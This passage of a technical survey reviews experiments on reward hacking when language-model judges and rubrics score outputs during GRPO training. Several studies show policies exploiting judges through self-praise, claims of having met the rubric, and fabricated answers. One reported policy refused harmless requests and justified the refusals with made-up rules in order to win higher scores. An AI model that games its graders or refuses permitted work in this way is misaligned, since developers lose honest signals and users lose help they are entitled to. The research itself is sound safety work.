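The function has clear names, a docstring, and no needless branches or unexplained numbers. A judge that literally applied the four-part rubric used earlier for this task would give it full marks, more than the 0.8 for the working solution A. A correctness gate would reduce its reward to zero because the function returns nothing. The example is hypothetical, and we can't tell from the analyzer experiments how often a real judge would make this mistake.

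### A quality reward that people could check

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* comes closer to the missing experiment because people compared the results. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without a quality score in the reward. The score came from a set of analyzers that look for faults such as overly complex functions, unused code, missing docstrings and unsafe handling of data. Each finding adds to a total $W$, from 0.5 for a minor note and 1 for a low-severity fault up to 10 for a critical one, and the score is

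$$r_{\text{quality}}=\frac{1}{1+W}$$

One low-severity finding halves the score from 1 to 0.5, while going from nine such findings to ten lowers it by less than 0.01. A policy therefore gains far more by removing a program's only fault than by removing one fault of many.

The total reward weighted quality at 0.5, tests at 0.3 and formatting at 0.2. A program that passes every test but has one medium-severity fault ($W=2.5$) earns about 0.64. An empty but properly formatted code block would earn 0.70 if the analyzers found no fault. A clean, working program earns the full 1.0, so the best policy still writes working code, but a weak model that rarely produces such a program might earn more by writing less.

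| Model | Quality score, without → with the quality reward | Share of tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Quality scores rose for all three models. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer is true only of the two larger ones. The smallest model passed 8.8 percentage points fewer tests. One would expect this if the changes that made its code cleaner also made it fail more often, but the averages alone can't confirm that they did.

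To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed expert programmers unlabeled pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order, and the programmers picked the one they thought was of higher quality. They picked the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). The interval treats the comparisons as independent, so it is somewhat too narrow if the same people or problems came up repeatedly.

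This is good evidence that training on the analyzers' score taught the model something people value. The preferred model also wrote shorter code on average, so a preference for longer programs can't explain the result. But its code also passed more tests, and some programmers may have chosen a solution because it worked. In the paper's example, the ordinary model's solution imports a library it never uses and hides possible errors. The preferred model's solution drops the import, adds type hints and handles empty input at the start, so the two differ in robustness as well as readability.

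Researchers could use the same design with a judge in place of the analyzers. To isolate readability, they would show people only pairs in which both solutions pass the tests, ask which would be easier to understand and change, and record the training judge's choice on each pair. If the judge chose the new code far more often than people did, some of the gain would be reward hacking. About 200 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, while detecting a preference of 55% with the same probability would require nearly 800.

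### Judges as the independent check

Kadam ran a related experiment with stronger models, but did not use the judges in training. A program earned the reward only if it passed its tests and had no findings from Pylint and two security analyzers. After GRPO training on this reward, two Gemma 4 models wrote code for tasks whose instructions already asked for readable or maintainable code. Two judges and human raters then scored the code from 1 to 5, with the judges' scores adjusted for length.

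Kadam compared the trained models with an alternative that needs no training. The original model writes four solutions, and the analyzers pick the one with the fewest faults among those that pass the public tests. The trained models used the same procedure, so any difference between them and the original model should come from training.

| Measure | 31B, one solution | 31B, best of 4 | 31B trained, best of 4 | 26B, one solution | 26B, best of 4 | 26B trained, best of 4 |
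|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Complexity per function | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's rating | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| HumanEval+ problems solved | 96.1% | 94.0% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| New contest problems solved | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.1% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

Training removed about a third of the issues that remained after choosing the best of four. Most other measures changed little. Any change in complexity was within the margin of error, and the judge's rating rose clearly for only one model. People rated the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on the five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.26. So the training mostly taught the models to avoid the issues that the analyzers flag, and improved readability slightly at best.

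The human ratings are too few to rule out a modest gain. Kadam and a colleague rated most of a sample of 440 solutions without knowing which technique had produced each one. The sample covered four models and all the techniques in the comparison, so if it was spread evenly, only about 20 solutions came from the models trained with GRPO. The correctness results are also hard to interpret. On HumanEval+, training made one model worse and the other better, but neither changed reliably on contest problems from after the models' release, which they can't have seen in training.

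Two differences may explain why the programmers in the earlier experiment saw a clear improvement. Robeyns and Aitchison started from small models that made obvious mistakes, so removing faults improved the code in ways people notice. Their control model also wrote its code without help, while Kadam's control used the analyzers to choose among four attempts. A judge-based experiment would need both kinds of control. If choosing the solution the judge scored highest out of four worked as well as training on its scores, developers could skip the training, though they would have to generate four solutions every time.

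Anyone looking only at analyzer findings would have reported a large gain in maintainability. When a judge provides the reward, the judge's ratings could mislead in the same way. Cost is not the main obstacle to a better experiment, since all of Kadam's fine-tuning, which covered many other techniques too, cost $5,900.

### A judge that accepted broken code

At least one project has used a judge's verdicts on code as the reward in GRPO, although the judge assessed correctness. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) compares the original Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two trained versions, one rewarded using tests and the other using a strong language-model judge. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of these models on 421 short Python problems. The earlier evaluation had saved 32 answers per problem, and Fetanat generated 128 new ones from the released models.

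The new answers were badly damaged. In the first run, 0.42% of the answers from the judge-trained model were empty or not valid Python. In the second, 66.90% were. Nearly all of these had a closing bracket with no matching opening one, as in this line:

```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

Python can't run a program that contains such a line. Yet when Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers, the model's Pass@32 score fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. Pass@$k$ estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ answers succeed, it is

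$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. With many attempts, this score is very forgiving. If a judge accepted each answer with an independent probability of only 10%, at least one of 32 would still get through about 97% of the time.

The forgiving metric is only part of the explanation, because the judge also made mistakes on individual answers. In the second run, it accepted 60.56% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers and 83.35% of the valid ones. More than half of the answers it accepted could not run. In training, where each answer receives its own reward, such a judge would favor valid code on average but also reward most of the invalid code.

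| | Original model | Trained on tests | Trained on a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers, first run | 0.39% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| Invalid answers, second run | 0.40% | 63.04% | 66.90% |
| Pass@128 according to the judge | 97.15% | 95.25% | 96.44% |
| The same, counting only valid Python | 97.15% | 66.27% | 66.51% |
| Pass@128 according to tests | 44.18% | 30.17% | 28.27% |

The model trained on tests was damaged almost as badly as the one trained with a judge, so the first three columns of numbers don't show that training with a judge caused the damage. Both models had also written valid code in the first run, after their training was complete. Something went wrong between the two runs, but the records are too incomplete to identify it. One possibility is a fault in loading the trained models, which came from local folders, while the original model came from a public source. The incident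 shows that a judge can overlook broken code, but it gives no evidence that a policy learned to exploit the judge.

A controlled test supports that conclusion. Fetanat added an extra bracket to between about 10% and 60% of the original model's answers. The share of valid answers fell as low as 39.9%, while the judge's Pass@32 score changed by at most 0.24 percentage points. The low test scores are a weaker measure of the models' ability because many problems did not give the function name the tests expected. In a separate run that supplied the names, the original model's Pass@128 on one of the two problem sets rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

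Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that parse next to every judge-based score. To *parse* a program is to work out its grammatical structure, and Python has a built-in function, `ast.parse`, that does this without running the program. It needs no tests and takes only a few lines:

```python
import ast

def is_valid(code):
    try:
        return bool(ast.parse(code).body)
    except SyntaxError:
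        return False
```

An unmatched bracket raises a `SyntaxError`, so the function returns `False`. Checking `.body` also rejects empty programs and programs that contain only comments, which `ast.parse` accepts. In Fetanat's data, none of the 70,239 invalid answers passed the tests. An alarm set anywhere between 1% and 50% invalid answers would have separated the healthy runs from the damaged ones, but Fetanat did not test how often harmless changes would trigger it.

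The check can't show that a program works correctly. The exam-score function that consists of a docstring parses, and only running it reveals that it counts nothing. When a correctness gate already runs every solution, invalid code earns no reward, so the check mainly helps to diagnose failures. It is more useful when a judge scores code without running it, as with the repository checklists.

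## How models learn to exploit rubric judges

The best-controlled experiments on how a policy exploits a rubric judge use medical questions, science questions and instruction-following tasks, and none of them trains a model to write code. They include a measure of quality that isn't used in training, which Kadam found missing for code. Researchers can use it to check whether answers have improved or only score higher.

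The experiments separate two causes. A *judge error* occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. A *rubric error* occurs when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something important or gives it too little weight. A more accurate judge reduces judge errors but not rubric errors.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a study of both causes in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, two in medicine and two in science. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, with all other settings the same. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science,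 compared with 92% for the strong judge.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,P_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

Here $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ at check $t$ but did not at the previous check, and $P_k(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the policy newly earns credit for ten equally weighted criteria. If all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count as rejected, so the estimate is conservative. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure, but includes every criterion the training judge credits, not just the new ones, and uses a single stronger judge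 instead of a panel.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, first check → end of training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong, range over training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel considered most of the credit the policy was newly learning to earn undeserved. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. With the strong judge, the share of newly earned credit that the panel considered undeserved showed no upward trend. Larger policies had the same problem with the weak judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run in medicine with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the undeserved share again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

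The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades answers to health questions against rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (a quarter, according to the paper's text). The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The weak judge scored only 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence against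 it is more convincing. Each configuration had only one training run, so the variation in rates between repeats is unknown.

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, and the researchers found a cheaper warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric:

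$$\Delta=\text{average of }\frac{\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, rubric})}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

A $\Delta$ near zero means the policy already tends to write as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. Under the weak judge, $\Delta$ stalled or reversed partway through training, while nothing in the judge's own score indicated that training should stop.

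### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described in general terms why the judge had been fooled in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. This function, with its body left out, could produce all three:

```python
MAX_RETRIES = 3  # maximum number of retries

def fetch(url, timeout):
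    """Download a page.

    url: address of the page
    timeout: how long to wait for a reply
    """
```

The most common type, at 36.0%, was a *partly met compound criterion*, where the criterion has several requirements and the answer meets only some. For example, the criterion might be "The docstring describes every argument and the return value," when the docstring describes both arguments but not the return value.

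*Inferred content*, where the judge fills in something the answer never states, made up 34.6%. Suppose the criterion is "A comment explains why the retry limit has its value." The comment above only repeats the name, but a judge may infer that three attempts are sensible for a network request and give credit for an explanation it supplied itself.

The remaining 29.4% were cases of *imprecise matching*, in which the judge accepts something related to the requirement. If the criterion is "The name of every duration includes its unit", `timeout` fails because it lacks a unit such as seconds or milliseconds, but a judge might pass it because the name clearly refers to a duration.

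The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one part of a two-part requirement, even though the grading prompt instructed the judges to fail a criterion unless every part of it held. A rubric writer can remove the opportunity for this error by making each part a separate criterion.

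### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

To look for rubric errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained policy's medical answers with those of the policy trained by the strong judge. When the models had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Because the same models judged both times, differences in their ability can't explain the reversal. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

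| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubric's weights may explain this, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers contained more false claims.

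Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it might mislead or bore the reader, so rubrics tend to check mostly for things an answer should include. Overall quality dropped in all four runs, but it dropped less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The drop that remained with the strong judge probably came mostly from the rubric, although Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational.

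When the models judged without the rubric, their prompt still included instructions to count false claims and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable in medicine, but they favor the untrained policy's shorter answers, so physicians' choices would be better evidence.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to that by using physician-written criteria held out from training. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model graded both using the same procedure, so the difference came from what the criteria measured.

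The paper attributes the problem to scoring answers by a weighted sum of rubric items. Correctly deciding that a patient needs emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write, so a policy can make up for a missed decision by adding easy items. To test this incentive before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about one point from rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

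Rubric training did not make answers worse in every field. In creative writing, two judges without a rubric almost never preferred the untrained model. In medicine, one preferred it in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. The judges disagreed in science, where one preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%, so a judge without a rubric is not a neutral standard either.

### Planting a known bias

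Researchers have to infer an ordinary judge's biases from its mistakes. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to the reward. Their model of a judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise underlies the theory given earlier. In CHERRL, one judge grades each answer against the rubric, which gives a *clean score* between 0 and 1. A second judge checks for one chosen feature, and the reward is the clean score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The researchers tried four features: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for eight settings.

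The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. In those six, its total reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or leveled off. The exceptions were warm closings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them there. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the total reward was well above the clean score and the feature was common among top-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common step.

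The onset varied from step 68 to step 478. To explain the difference, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(F\mid G)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(F\mid G)\bigr)}{P(F\mid \text{not }G)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(F\mid \text{not }G)\bigr)}$$

$F$ means that an answer has the rewarded feature, and $G$ means that it is good, with a clean score above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and 10% of the others had the feature, the odds of having it would be 0.25 and about 0.11, and the odds ratio would be 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in good answers than in the others.

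| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A policy probably finds a judge's bias sooner when the favored feature is more common in good answers. As the policy learns to write better answers, it also produces that feature more often and so receives the bonus more often. When the feature is more common in poor answers, their lower clean scores offset part of the bonus. If answers with self-praise score 0.2 lower on average, a bonus of 0.5 leaves them only 0.3 ahead. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, and the size of the bonus also matters. On HealthBench,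 the onset for particular words came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the exploited feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in five of the six settings. The exception was the fixed format. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

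The policies also did worse on benchmarks without the bonus. The table gives scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and scores on HealthBench for the models trained on HealthBench prompts.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
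| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | no exploitation |
| Bonus for a warm closing | no exploitation | 43.2 |

On IFBench, all three exploiting models scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, two kept a small part of the gain from clean training, but the self-praising model scored well below its starting point. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language-model judge, showed little of this damage. The self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits also raise the scores given by Arena-Hard's judge.

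Policies learn to praise themselves even when researchers don't add a reward for it. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that in early instruction-following experiments, a model misled the judge by adding statements that it had followed every instruction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how much such claims can raise scores. They first fine-tuned a model on answers that a stronger model had written to satisfy science rubrics, then trained it with a rubric judge. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for referring to the rubric or describing their own merits. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model prepared differently before the same rubric training had only 1.7% of its responses flagged and lost almost no score, so the starting policy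 made a large difference.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge usually has several flaws, and a policy can exploit one only if it happens to produce the right kind of output. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two quantities they can measure before training:

$$\text{exposure}=n\times p\times a$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain a given pattern, and $a$ is the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A pattern that appears in 4% and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times, so the policy should discover it first even though the judge rejects it more often.

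The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Judges only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one, but some also accepted a lone brace or a bare claim of correctness. The untrained policy wrote such things in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that contained 14 such patterns in varying amounts. The policy then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one most common in the fine-tuning examples, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

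The policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the other in only one. The more accurate judge scored 0.979 on an ordinary accuracy test, against 0.933 for the other, but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13%. High average accuracy does little to prevent exploitation if a judge's errors are concentrated on outputs the policy can easily produce.

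All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In groups of eight responses, of which the judge accepts a share $q$, an accepted response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted response has an advantage of 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of responses, as it did on hard problems early in training, and 0.70 when it accepts 64%, as it did on easy ones. A fake answer to a hard problem is often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so the update reinforces it strongly.

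Exposure and the odds ratio describe different situations. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied replace the answer, so they never accompany a correct one. The features in CHERRL can appear alongside a real answer, so whether that answer tends to be good also matters.

### Judges that think before they score

A *reasoning judge* writes out its thinking before it gives a score, while a non-reasoning judge gives the score straight away. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared the two on general instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used GPT-OSS-120B, also Scale AI's strong judge, as a "gold" standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores from 0 to 9, used those judges to train three policies, and had the gold judge grade the results.

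Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned high scores from that judge and poor ones from the gold judge. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, nor did a rubric that the gold judge had written for each instruction. When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, their gold scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

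The judges' agreement with the gold judge did not predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 with the gold judge, but the policy trained with it did badly under the gold judge. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a lower alpha of 0.86, yet the policy trained with it did very well.

The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge earned its high scores by refusing harmless requests, justifying the refusals with rules it had made up, and adding favorable assessments of its own response. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt to target it, but the gold judge still gave it high scores. The same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons on the second version of Arena-Hard,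 where GPT-4.1 was the judge. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3.

The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, so they probably picked up its blind spots along with its standards. A policy that found one of those blind spots would then score well with both judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges that had not seen the gold judge's reasoning earned high scores only from the training judge, which supports this explanation. More thinking also raised the final gold scores, but those scores came from a judge that the policies had learned to deceive. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that reasoning judges produce better answers, and it is a strong reason to read samples of a policy's output.

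### What should carry over to code

The three kinds of undeserved credit should also occur with code. They are errors in comparing a text with a written requirement, and rubrics for code contain the same kinds of requirement, as the `fetch` example illustrates. Their proportions also barely changed between medicine and science, or between judges of very different strength.

Exposure and the odds ratio can help predict which biases a policy would find first. Language models already write many comments, docstrings and type hints, and well-written programs often contain them. A judge that gives too much credit for any of these would probably teach the policy to overuse it early in training. The overuse could be hard to notice at first because the code would be improving at the same time. Comments that praise the code can also raise scores, since Moon and colleagues found that the words "correct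 code" made judges more lenient. But if the starting policy rarely writes such comments, it would probably discover them late or never. Developers can check how often it writes them by sampling its code before training.

Exploits that replace the answer are less likely to carry over to code, as long as training uses a correctness gate. Fan and colleagues point out that tests are strict, while a reward from a neural network constrains the policy less and is easier to exploit. A refusal or a claim of success fails the tests, whatever score the judge gives it. In the mathematics experiments, fake answers spread on hard problems because they earned rewards when real attempts failed. A gate removes that reward, so a code judge's biases should matter most on easier tasks, where every solution passes. The gate doesn't constrain the comments or names that the policy writes.

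The damage that rubric errors would do is harder to estimate. Many faults in code are easy to name, such as an unexplained number or a needless branch, so a code rubric can give faults much more weight than the medical rubrics did. Tests also catch some of the mistakes that come with longer answers, but they don't catch false comments. A rubric that mostly asks for docstrings, comments and error handling would reward their presence rather than their quality, as the medical rubrics did. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since rubric training seemed to help in creative writing but do harm in medicine.

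Developers can test for a bad incentive before training by editing working code, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with clinical answers. The three versions of the `PASS_MARK` line shown earlier would work for this. If the comment that repeats the code raises the reward about as much as the useful one, the policy has an incentive to write unnecessary comments.

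## Tests of ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit

A developer who finds that a rubric rewards useless comments can rewrite it before training starts. A stronger judge would not fix this flaw, because it would only apply the same rubric more accurately. Other remedies change which criteria count at each step during training, or warn that the policy has begun to exploit the reward. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on medicine, science and general questions, so it is uncertain how well they would work for code quality.

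### Repairing rubrics before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for rubric errors. Their method, RubricArmor, has one model write an answer meant to pass every criterion and still fail the task. If the judge gives it full marks, another model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks the answer for a serious defect. If it finds one, a third model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without a change.

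Suppose a code rubric includes "The function has a docstring." The attacking model could submit this:

```python
def count_passing(scores):
    """Return the average score."""
    return sum(score >= PASS_MARK for score in scores)
```

The docstring is false, but the function meets the criterion. A repair might change it to "The docstring correctly states what the function returns."

The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two responses in nine sets of labeled pairs. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in one attempt were right 70.1% of the time on average. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. RubricArmor's gains were smaller on the two coding sets, from 69.2% to 72.6% and from 69.0% to 71.7%. The labels in the first coding set depend on correctness, so that result is weak evidence about readability.

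Writing out the bad answer was important. When the model only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, so asking a model to criticize its own rubric is a poor substitute. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer than the originals, with 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 general chat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the one-attempt rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers didn't track whether the training judge's scores diverged from a stronger judge's. The training judge was GPT-4.1-mini and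 the final judge was GPT-4.1, so both may also miss the same flaws.

Repairing a rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but it is done only once, before training. For a fixed style guide, the added compute would be negligible. The greater risk is that the checking model wrongly confirms a defect, so that the repaired rubric penalizes good answers. With code, this could turn a matter of taste into a rule.

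### Rubrics for tasks that can't be done

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether rubrics reward a made-up answer over an honest admission that the task is impossible. Each of their 169 tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that the documents don't support. One task asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no such figure and report no trials on preventing infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

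The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer to exploit each rubric, a weaker Claude model scored it against an honest answer, and Opus 5 checked it for unsupported claims. They counted a rubric as exploited if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Opus 5 had 8% of its rubrics exploited and GPT-5.4 mini had 26%, with the other models in between. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%.

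Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for testing three models.

The rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, three checking models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The rubrics did better when nobody was trying to exploit them. In a small test, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the answer the rubric scored highest was always honest. Reinforcement learning probably falls between these two conditions, because nobody tells the policy to cheat but training reinforces any unsupported answer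 that happens to score well.

The experiment involved no code and no training, but a code rubric can also include criteria that can't be met honestly. If nothing in the task gives a reason for the retry limit, for example, the policy can earn credit for "A comment explains why the retry limit has its value" only by inventing one, and a false explanation is worse than none. A safer criterion would require an explanation only where the task or the codebase supplies it. To run the full test on code, developers would need an honest answer and a list of unsupported claims for every task, which takes much more work than editing a rubric.

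### Randomly dropping criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) addresses drift during training. If a judge gives undeserved credit on one criterion, a fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. The proposed remedy changes the reward as follows:

1. For each prompt, the training system removes a random share of the criteria, such as half, but always keeps at least three.
2. It scores all the answers to that prompt on the remaining criteria and divides by their total weight.
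3. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the policy as usual.
4. At the next training step, the system draws a new subset.

Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method adds no judging cost.

The system has to grade all answers to a prompt on the same subset of criteria, or their scores would not be comparable. In the exam-score example, solution A meets every criterion except the one on the docstring. Its score is 1.0 if the system drops that criterion, but 5/7, or about 0.71, if it drops the one on names. Two identical copies of A could therefore get different rewards if they were graded on different subsets.

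Dropout has its largest effect when a single criterion separates the answers. In the earlier group of four equally good solutions, undeserved credit for comments gave one solution an advantage of 1.73. If that credit comes from a single criterion, 50% dropout removes it half the time, which makes all four rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The average advantage therefore falls to about 0.87. When solutions differ on many criteria, some differences nearly always remain, and GRPO scales them back up to full size. Dropout thus weakens the influence of any one criterion compared with broad improvement, whether or not the credit is deserved. The paper offers a similar argument as motivation, not as an established explanation.

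The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy's answers on outside benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

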